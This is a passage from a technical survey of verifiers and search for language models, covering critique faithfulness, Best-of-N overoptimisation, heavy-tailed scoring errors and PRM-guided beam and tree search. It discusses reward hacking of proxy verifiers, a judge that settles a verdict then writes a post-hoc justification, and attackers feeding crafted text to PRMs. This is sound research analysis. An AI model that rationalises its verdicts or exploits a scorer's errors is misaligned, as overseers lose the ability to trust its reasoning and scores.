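Wang and colleagues describe such cases as correct judgements for incorrect reasons. But they measure agreement with people, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than to faithfulness. If o3-mini really chose the advertisements because of their emoji and label, its critique was a faithful account of a poor judgement. A critique that matched all four expert reasons could still be unfaithful if something else had determined the verdict.

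Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, assess critiques without comparing them to human ones. They check whether a critique's claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences between the two answers, and whether its claims are enough to support the verdict. For the last check, they calculate the lowest support for the verdict that is compatible with the verified claims:

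$$B = \min_{d} \; v \sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

Here *v* is 1 if the verdict favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. Each criterion *k* has a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The comparison $d_k$ runs from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring the first answer, and the critique's verified claims limit it to a range. If *B* is positive, the verdict holds wherever each $d_k$ falls within its range.

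Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4. A critique establishes that the first answer is better on correctness by at least 0.5, but does not cover clarity. In the worst case, the second answer is clearer by 1, and *B* is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1, or −0.1, so the critique does not justify its verdict for the first answer. If it had also established that the two answers were equally clear, *B* would be 0.3 and the verdict would be justified.

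Training on these assessments improved the verdicts as well as the critiques. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, accuracy on RM-Bench was 76.2%, compared with 73.5% for a version trained only on whether its verdicts were correct. But a judge could still settle on a verdict and then write a sound argument for it. Sun and colleagues' scores measure the quality of the argument, so they would not detect this.

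A more direct test is to interfere with the written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and measure how much this changes the probability of its final answer. If the answer is just as likely after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards only for correct answers. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero.

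These models were solving problems rather than grading solutions, so the result may not carry over to generative verifiers. The same test would work on verifiers, by cutting the critique short and seeing whether the verdict changes. Yu and colleagues also found that rewarding causal importance increased it without reducing accuracy, which suggests that training can make written reasons matter more.

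A critique therefore partly answers the objection, because it gives an observer specific claims to check, which a bare number can't. But to count as the reason for a score, it must also pass a causal test, since a critique can come before the verdict in the text without having caused it.

### When a readout is the better predictor

A post-hoc readout can still be better than a decision-driving score for some purposes. Suppose a probe reads the generator's activations in the four-candidate example and gives A a 0.30 chance of being correct and B a 0.85 chance. The probe is right about both candidates, while the verifier ranks them in the wrong order. If the system only logs the probe's output, it still returns A.

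If the probe has been more accurate than the verifier, it is the better way to judge whether A is correct, but explaining why the system returned A requires the verifier's score. The probe might also reveal something about the generator's internal state, which the verifier's score doesn't measure.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional example of an unfaithful but useful signal. A system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn which answers to trust, although the highlights do not show how the system reached them.

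If the developers replaced the verifier's scores with the probe's, the probe's scores would determine the choice, and the system would return B. The probe might not be as accurate in this role as it was as a readout, because the system would now be selecting the candidates that the probe rates most highly.

### What each meaning allows an observer to say

"Faithful" has had several meanings in this discussion, and each supports a different statement.

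| Meaning of "faithful" | What to check | What an observer can then say |
|---|---|---|
| The score caused the choice | Change the score and rerun the selection rule | "The system returned A because A scored highest. If A had scored below 0.88, it would have returned B." |
| The explanation represents the reasoning process (Jacovi and Goldberg) | Which part of the system the explanation covers | "The ranking explains the selection step. It doesn't explain how the generator wrote A or why the verifier preferred it." |
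| The computation mirrors a valid argument (Creswell and Shanahan) | Where each statement came from and whether each inference follows | "This conclusion follows from the statements that the system was given." |
| The critique gives the real reasons for the score | Whether its claims are true and whether changing it changes the score | "The verifier gave A a high score for these reasons, and they are sound." |
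| The score is a faithful metric: it caused the choice and is accurate | The rerun above, and the outcomes of many selected answers with similar scores | "The system chose A for its score, and about 91% of the answers it selects with such scores are correct." |

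## What happens to the score as more candidates are searched?

Under Best-of-N, a new candidate replaces the current leader only if it scores higher, so the winning score never falls as candidates are added. The true reward may not rise with it. In some searches the answers keep improving but the score increasingly overstates their quality, and in others the answers get worse. A developer can correct an overstated score, but if the answers are getting worse, the developer needs a smaller search, a different selection rule or a better verifier.

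### The winner's curse

In Best-of-N, the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the verifier has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term economists use for auctions. When bidders have to estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid often comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay.

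A small model shows how this works. Suppose each candidate's score is its true reward plus an error:

$$s = v + e$$

The true reward *v* and the error *e* are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, so it has variance 2. If $m_N$ is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$. Since *v* and *e* have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average, so the winner's true reward averages $m_N/\sqrt{2}$.

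| N | Winning score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows from 0.73 with 4 candidates to 2.29 with 1,000. The true reward of the chosen answer also roughly triples, so the larger search is still worthwhile.

The even split comes from the equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version for normal variables. When both have mean 0, a candidate with score *s* has an expected true reward of

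$$E[v \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the errors had variance 4, a score of 5 would correspond to an expected true reward of only 1. But the expected true reward is the same fraction of the score at every score, so it always rises with the score. Under these assumptions, searching more candidates never lowers the expected true reward of the one chosen.

Someone who knew the two variances could also correct the score. If the variances were equal, halving every score would make the scores accurate on average without changing which answers the system returns.

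In this model, a candidate that scores 3.31 has an expected true reward of 1.66 whether it was the only candidate or the best of many, so selection itself doesn't cause the overstatement. Searching makes scores that high common. If the expected true reward equaled the score at every level for the problem at hand, the winner's curse would disappear.

### Accurate on average, wrong after a search

Verifiers rarely meet that condition, because developers usually check their accuracy over many problems at once. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on the easy half of problems and 10% of the time on the hard half. The verifier gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.

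When the system samples one answer per problem, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct, so the score looks accurate. Most of those high-scoring answers are to easy problems. When the system samples many answers per problem, it finds one that scores 0.9 for almost every problem, including the hard ones. The selected answers all still score 0.9, but only 74% of them are correct (99% on the easy problems and 50% on the hard ones).

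*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a verifier for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The verifier's average score for a task was correlated with how often candidates solved it (r = 0.59), a sign that part of what it had learned was which tasks are easy. The chance that a correct candidate outscored a wrong one was 0.79 when all tasks were pooled, but 0.75 within a single task, where Best-of-N makes its choice.

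The hard problems also show how a search can stall. Let *a* be the chance that a candidate is correct and passes the verifier, and *b* the chance that it passes at all. If the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, and a search with no passes counts as a failure, Iyengar's formula for the chance of returning a correct answer is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{b}\left(1 - (1-b)^N\right)$$

For the hard problems, *a* is 0.09 and *b* is 0.18.

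| N | Coverage | Correct answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

After 16 candidates, extra samples mostly add correct answers that the verifier can't distinguish from wrong ones. Iyengar reports a similar gap for majority voting, which he treats as a kind of verifier. On problems from the MATH dataset, voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct leveled off at about 43% accuracy, although 98% of the problems had at least one correct sample.

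### Errors that make the choice worse

A stalled search wastes computation but doesn't make the answers worse. They get worse only if large scoring errors become more common than high true rewards among the highest-scoring candidates.

Suppose a second verifier scores 999 candidates in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one triggers a fault that adds a random amount to its score, so large that the candidate's quality no longer affects its rank. Good and bad candidates are equally likely to trigger the fault. The table compares this verifier with the noisy one from the first model.

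| N | True reward, noisy verifier | True reward, verifier with a rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The second verifier is better in small searches because its scores are almost always exact. But with 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and if one does, it wins. With 10,000, the winner has almost certainly triggered the fault, so it is no better than a single random sample.

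Statisticians say that a distribution like this has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. (Strictly, the term applies to errors with no upper limit.) Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the tail of the error can decide how the search ends. They consider the average true reward of outputs that score above a threshold *t*. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then

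$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[v \mid v + e \geq t] = E[v]$$

Selecting for extreme scores then gives no improvement over the average output. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, as in a normal distribution, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit as the score threshold *t* rises. Selecting outputs above a threshold isn't identical to Best-of-N, but Best-of-N with a large N also returns outputs from the extreme top of the score range.

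A candidate can score 10 with a true reward of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true reward of 0 and an error of 10. If reward and error are both normal with variance 1, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, so high scores nearly always contain some real quality. Suppose instead that the errors have a heavy tail, in which an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. A true reward of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than one of 0, so the second combination, an average candidate with a huge error, is now about 17,000 times as likely as the first.

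Even if a verifier's errors are light-tailed, more searching may not keep raising the true reward if the errors depend on the candidate's quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The verifier scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but its errors on candidates with true rewards between −1 and 1 are normal with variance 4. These errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores almost all go to middling candidates. Among candidates scoring above a threshold, the average true reward tends to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better middling candidates need a smaller error to reach a given score. With either value, the gain from searching is bounded, which it would not be if the errors were independent of quality.

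In practice, a reward model's errors may depend on the quality of the output, because the model learns from ordinary outputs and a large search finds unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Picking long answers helps when there are only a few samples, but a search over thousands may find answers far longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more no longer improves quality.

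Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave similar results on random strings of tokens. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could observe the scores but not the errors in them. Also, a sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs that occur once in a million.

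To probe further into the tail, they ran an algorithm that edits a text token by token to raise its score. The best text it found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so a sampler would need about $e^{1340}$ attempts to find it. Best-of-N is therefore safe from strings like this, but an attacker who can submit text directly to the verifier, as Tiwari and colleagues did with PRMs, doesn't face that limit.

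### Measured curves

In Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 experiments on grade-school mathematics, accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until the system was choosing among about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions helped, which makes it harder for one overrated solution to decide the result. The best number of solutions to include in the vote grew with the search. It was three to five when there were 100 solutions and about 30 when there were 3,200.

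To trace such a curve in detail, researchers need to know the true reward of a huge number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a model:

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true reward. They called it the "gold" reward model.
2. It compared pairs of answers to the same prompts, 100,000 pairs in all, and always preferred the answer it scored higher.
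3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences.
4. The system chose answers by their proxy scores, and the gold model then scored the chosen answers.

They measured the size of the search by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between Best-of-N and the generator. The gold score of the chosen answer followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

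Here *R* is the improvement over the generator's average answer, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The α term gives the initial rate of improvement, and the β term bends the curve downwards, so that it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the improvement in gold score would peak at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 candidates, and return to zero at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million.

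Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. But it can't hold for every number of candidates, because it predicts that the gold score falls without limit. With enough candidates, Best-of-N settles on the output the proxy scores highest, and that output has a fixed gold score.

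Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β, and more training data generally did too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance at predicting preferences. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger generator had less to gain.

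The winner's curse with normal errors can't explain the fall in true reward, because under it the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues associate the winner's curse with a reduced α, and attribute the β term mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested and also suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. The curves fit either explanation, and neither group measured the errors directly.

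The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt the results can jump about, as they did when the researchers asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and chose answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
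| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 search found the correct answer to the riddle, a sponge, but the larger searches did not. The table also shows a weakness in the experiment's design, because the gold model itself scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, so the curves don't show the gold model's own errors about human preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

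### Can the curve turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues try to show mathematically which shapes such a curve can take. They rank all of the generator's possible outputs by score and write *r*(*u*) for the true reward at percentile *u*, with *u* running from 0 to 1. The average true reward under Best-of-N is then

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is the density of the winner's percentile, the same one that gives the KL formula. The theorem says that *f* either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That allows four regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues distinguish by how the true reward changes at the two ends of the score range:

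| Regime | True reward at the lowest scores | True reward at the highest scores | Effect of a larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises or is level | Rises or is level | Improves throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves |
| Immediate decline | Falls or is level | Falls or is level | Declines throughout |

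The paper calls this result the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", a name that overstates it. Monotonic improvement is one of the four regimes, so the theorem doesn't show that every imperfect verifier will be hacked. The noisy verifier in the first model above is imperfect and never makes the choice worse.

The theorem is also too strong as the paper states it, because it is supposed to hold for any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the score are correct, as are those in the top 1%, and all others are wrong. The chance of returning a correct answer is then $0.6^N - 0.4^N + 1 - 0.99^N$:

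| N | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 100 | 63% |

This curve rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with *N*. The conclusion still holds if the true reward has at most one turning point as the score percentile rises. This is plausible for a verifier that works well on ordinary outputs and fails only on extreme ones, but a developer would have to check it.

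Even when the condition holds, the turning point can come too early to be useful. Suppose the true reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the lowest fifth of scores and then falls steadily back to 0. This case counts as reward hacking in the four-regime table, but the average true reward is 0.5 with one sample and 0.4 with two. The peak lies below *N* = 1, so in practice any search lowers the average true reward.

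Khalaf and colleagues first built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When they limited this disagreement to the top 5% of 60,000 answers, choosing less greedily gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary Best-of-N, starting at about 50 candidates. With 50 candidates, the winner has a 92% chance of coming from that top 5%, so a verifier that is right about 95% of outputs can be wrong about most of the outputs it selects.

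They also trained small proxies to imitate a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% of the preference labels corrupted. Some of these proxies produced the familiar rise and fall. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best policy was to ignore it. The researchers tune the size of the search with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which assumes that the curve has a single peak. If a curve has two turning points, an algorithm that looks for where it levels off could stop at a trough instead.

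### Why small searches don't predict large ones

When every answer is either right or wrong, the verifier's ROC curve shows how results will change as more candidates are searched. For one question, each score threshold gives a *true positive rate*, the share of correct answers that score above it, and a *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates from near zero to one, and the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

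Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy on a question depends only on this curve and on how often the generator is right. They study Best-of-N alongside rejection sampling, in which the system keeps generating until an answer scores above the threshold. If the generator is right with probability π, the accuracy of rejection sampling at a false positive rate *F* is

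$$A = \frac{\pi\, T(F)}{\pi\, T(F) + (1-\pi)F}$$

where *T*(*F*) is the true positive rate at that point. A stricter threshold requires more samples and moves the system towards the lower left corner of the curve. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, accuracy in the limit of unlimited sampling is

$$A_\infty = \frac{\pi\, T'(0)}{\pi\, T'(0) + (1-\pi)}$$

The slope *T*′(0) is a measure of how readily correct answers get the very highest scores, relative to wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time and the slope is 6, accuracy tends to 60% as more candidates are searched. If the slope is 1, accuracy ends at 20%, where it started, and if it is 0, accuracy tends to zero. When some correct answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy reaches 100%.

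Best-of-N and rejection sampling approach the same limit in accuracy. Rejection sampling reaches it with less computation under weak assumptions, but the number of samples it needs varies between runs, and it is harder to run in parallel. Iyengar proves a matching result for Best-of-N when scores are grouped into levels. Accuracy then tends to the share of answers at the highest reachable score level that are correct.

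Small searches mostly reject the worst candidates, so their results depend instead on the upper right corner of the curve, where the threshold is low. The curve's shape at one corner places few constraints on its shape at the other. The following three verifiers score answers to a question that the generator gets right half the time. All of them pass 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

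- **Pass/fail** gives every passing answer the same score.
- **Wrong favourite** also gives a special top score to one in 100 wrong answers.
- **Right favourite** gives the top score to one in 100 correct answers instead.

If Best-of-N breaks ties at random, its accuracy is:

| N | Pass/fail | Wrong favourite | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| 64 | 80% | 59% | 85% |
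| 1,000 | 80% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Only one answer in 200 gets the special score, so a test with 64 samples has a 73% chance of containing no such answer. With four candidates, a developer would need thousands of trials to tell the verifiers apart, even though with 1,000 candidates one verifier is nearly always right and another is nearly always wrong.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for rejection sampling in general, a developer can't predict accuracy at larger search budgets from accuracy measured at smaller ones. Whatever the measurements, some verifiers consistent with them would reach 100% accuracy with more search, and others would collapse to zero. They prove a similar result for Best-of-N. Accuracy can't collapse if the ROC curve is concave, which means that answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. But even then, accuracy could stay where it is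 or climb to 100%, and the developer can't tell which from the measurements.

Experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers tested the theory on grade-school and competition mathematics. On one question, two verifiers gave almost the same accuracy in small searches but different accuracy in larger ones, as the theory predicted. The proofs apply to one question at a time. Across a whole benchmark, accuracy may keep rising on some questions and collapse on others, so the average can still look good when a larger search is already reducing accuracy on some questions.

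The result rules out reliable extrapolation from small searches alone, but a developer may only need to know which of several set-ups will do best. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, to choose how many candidates to generate, which models to use and how much verification to do. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight. However, SPLIT was no better than simple curve fitting at forecasting the accuracy of top-score selection in searches far larger than the pilot. Comparing set-ups is easier because an error that affects all the forecasts equally doesn't change which one ranks first.

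## Does scoring every step make the problem worse?

Beam search and tree search use the verifier after every step, so it has many more chances to make a mistake than in best-of-N, which uses it only once. Early mistakes also do more damage, because dropping a good first step removes every solution that would have followed from it.

In return, step-level search can move much further from the generator's usual output. In the earlier example, Best-of-N would need about 460,000 complete solutions to match it. With most PRMs tested, this advantage has not outweighed the extra mistakes. Some systems from 2026 beat Best-of-N, mainly by changing the verifier's input or how the search uses its scores.

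### Why early mistakes cost more

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats Best-of-N as a one-step beam search, and so regards the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured as a special case of a wider problem. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse multi-step search in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. A search fails once it keeps no viable partial solution, and later scores cannot repair this.

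In their model, the verifier's score is the true value of a partial solution plus a bounded systematic error and some normally distributed noise. Suppose that the systematic error is zero, and that viable candidates are all better than the others by two standard deviations of the noise. Given one candidate of each kind, the verifier would prefer the viable one 92% of the time. If the search keeps only the top candidate out of eight, its chances are:

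| Viable candidates at each step | Keeps a viable one at one step | Keeps a viable one at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 of 8 | 71% | 3% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both rows. In the second, any of seven non-viable candidates could get a lucky score, and only one viable candidate can beat them. The same noise is therefore much more harmful when the generator is weak. Keeping several candidates helps, because the search then fails only if several non-viable ones outrank every viable one, but Joo and Klabjan prove that the risk still multiplies from step to step.

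Their definition makes failure look more final than it usually is. A language model can correct an earlier mistake, so few partial solutions are hopeless. A bad choice more often lowers the search's chance of success than eliminates it.

Independent solutions must also get through every step, and they do so without any help from a verifier. Take a ten-step problem and compare four complete solutions with a search that keeps one candidate per step:

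| Generator's accuracy per step | At least one of four solutions is flawless | Accuracy per step that the search needs to match this |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 57% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.7% |

A verifier only slightly better than chance is enough to match independent sampling when the steps are hard, but it must be almost perfect when they are easy. The comparison favors independent sampling, because it doesn't account for Best-of-N still having to pick out the flawless solution.

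In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues similarly found that beam search can overoptimise on easy problems and that it helped more on moderately difficult ones.

### An early lead that disappears

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the coverage of beam search with that of repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions. They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and trained a value model and a PRM for each generator. The beam search generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept.

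With one finished solution per problem, PRM-guided search on GSM8K was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it was about five points behind. On MATH, value-guided search lost its lead at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

The results for DeepSeekMath show how this depends on difficulty. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points:

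| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search lost the most coverage on the harder problems, where it should be most useful. It lost even more when the training data included no problems from the tested level. With the value model, for example, the deficit on level 4 grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points.

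To find out why searches failed, the researchers had the generator complete each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. Across six combinations of generator and dataset, 77.1% to 88.6% of failed value-guided searches had valid partial solutions at some step but discarded them all. In the rest, the generator produced no valid partial solution at some step. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for PRM-guided search.

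Those percentages probably overstate how often the verifier made a clear mistake. A partial solution that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, so it would often count as valid. Even a good verifier might drop it for a more promising one.

Coverage also favours repeated sampling, because independent solutions tend to differ, while the survivors of a beam search often share their first steps and therefore their early mistakes. But a user who receives one answer cares whether it is correct. If repeated sampling covers 90% of problems and the final selection finds a correct solution on two-thirds of those, the system is right 60% of the time. A beam search that covers only 75% of problems would be right about 68% of the time if the final selection succeeded on nine-tenths of them. Yu and colleagues point out that coverage equals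 accuracy when a perfect checker makes the final choice, as in automatic theorem proving.

The comparison matches the number of finished solutions, not the amount of text generated. Beam search generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution, which makes its loss at 32 solutions more striking and its early lead less impressive. A system that has tried eight versions of every step should beat a single attempt, so best-of-8 would be a fairer comparison for that early lead.

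The researchers tried two ways of relying less on the value model's scores for partial solutions. One was to choose candidates at random while favoring those with high scores, as soft Best-of-N does with finished answers. This raised the share of steps at which the search kept a valid candidate by up to 11.8 points. The other was to complete each candidate once and use the value model's score for the finished solution, which gave gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. The same value model was therefore more useful for choosing steps when it scored the finished solutions they led to.

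### Tree search against Best-of-8

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, made the comparison with Best-of-8 on 23 sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them. Average accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% |
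| Greedy search, six candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over eight | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems. No search method did significantly better than Best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS weren't significantly worse either, but they generated considerably more text. Best-first search did badly, partly because it finished fewer solutions.

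Searching harder for a high score did not help. Greedy search with 20 candidates per step reached 71.2%, slightly less than with six. The researchers also designed a method that keeps sampling candidates until the expected improvement in the score is too small to justify sampling more. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%.

They attribute the result to the PRM's weakness at scoring unfinished solutions. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. At most distances from the end, the correlation was also lower on problem sets outside the PRM's training data.

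Part of the fall from 0.5 to 0.37 would occur even with a perfect value model. Ten steps from the end, the generator may still make or correct a mistake, so the outcome is harder to predict than at the last step. The fall therefore shows that a search has a weaker signal early on, when its choices matter most, but it does not prove that the PRM is worse at judging early steps. The version of MCTS in this experiment used PRM scores only from finished solutions, and it had the best average rank among the tree searches across the problem sets.

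The experiment used one generator and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses. The generator was already accurate on most of these problems, which left little room for search to help. A weaker generator or a better PRM could change the result.

### When step-level search wins

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report such a change. Their verifier writes a critique of each step and then marks the step as correct or incorrect. To judge a step, it reads the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them, and the later steps. During a search, the later steps don't exist yet, so the generator first completes each candidate.

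Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers in two ways with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. In one, the verifier chose among eight finished solutions. In the other, it chose among eight candidates at every step. Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was:

| Verifier | Best-of-8 | Choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 44.3% | 43.0% |
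| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| GPRM-4B | 50.1% | 55.0% |
| GPRM-14B | 51.0% | 55.0% |

All six older PRMs did worse when used to choose at every step, which extends Cinquin's finding to more verifiers. GPRM did clearly better, mainly because it read the later steps. An early version of GPRM-4B reached 48.6% in step-level search without the later steps and 55.0% with them. The same change added only 2.2 points under Best-of-8.

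Most of GPRM's lead over Best-of-8 comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where choosing at every step raised GPRM-4B's accuracy from 63.0% to 85.0%. On the other five benchmarks, the average gain was 1.7 points for GPRM-4B and 0.2 for GPRM-14B. The search also processed about 60% more tokens than Best-of-8. That total would have been enough to generate about 13 complete solutions. Step-level search can outperform Best-of-8, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

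Joo and Klabjan changed the selection rule and left the verifier alone. Similar partial solutions tend to get similar errors in their scores, so a beam can fill up with near-copies that the verifier overrates for the same reason. Their method keeps the set of candidates with the highest value of

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is a candidate's score, and $k_{ij}$ measures how similar two candidates are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *B* reflects how large the verifier's errors might be. Under the paper's assumptions about those errors, the verifier could have overrated the whole set by at most the second term.

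Suppose a search may keep two of three candidates, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. The first two are nearly identical, and the third is unrelated to both. With *B* = 0.5, the first two are worth 1.78 − 1.00, or 0.78, and the first and third are worth 1.60 − 0.71, or 0.89. The method therefore keeps the first and third, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the first two. Joo and Klabjan report that the method improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average. It beat methods that score whole solutions and other step-level methods in 14 of 16 settings, without retraining.

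*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) supports part of the case for step-level search, though through a different comparison. It tests two systems that use the same kind of score. One only stops weak solutions early, while the other, Gambit, also branches new attempts from promising ones, which gives a good beginning more chances to become a correct solution. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, Gambit was 7.7 percentage points more accurate on one set of competition problems and 5.2 points on another.

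A PRM's training affects how well it guides a search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a PRM on step labels and final answers together. In a beam search that kept four partial solutions and generated 12 continuations of each, the larger version of this PRM beat a value model by 4.9% on two maths benchmarks.

Outside mathematics, the results are more mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language-model judge rated partial answers to open-ended questions by their potential to become good complete answers. Beam search improved with a larger budget and beat a single direct answer in most comparisons. It did worse than the direct answer with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, particularly when the budget was small. Best-of-N with the judge improved steadily as N grew.

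### How small errors grow with length

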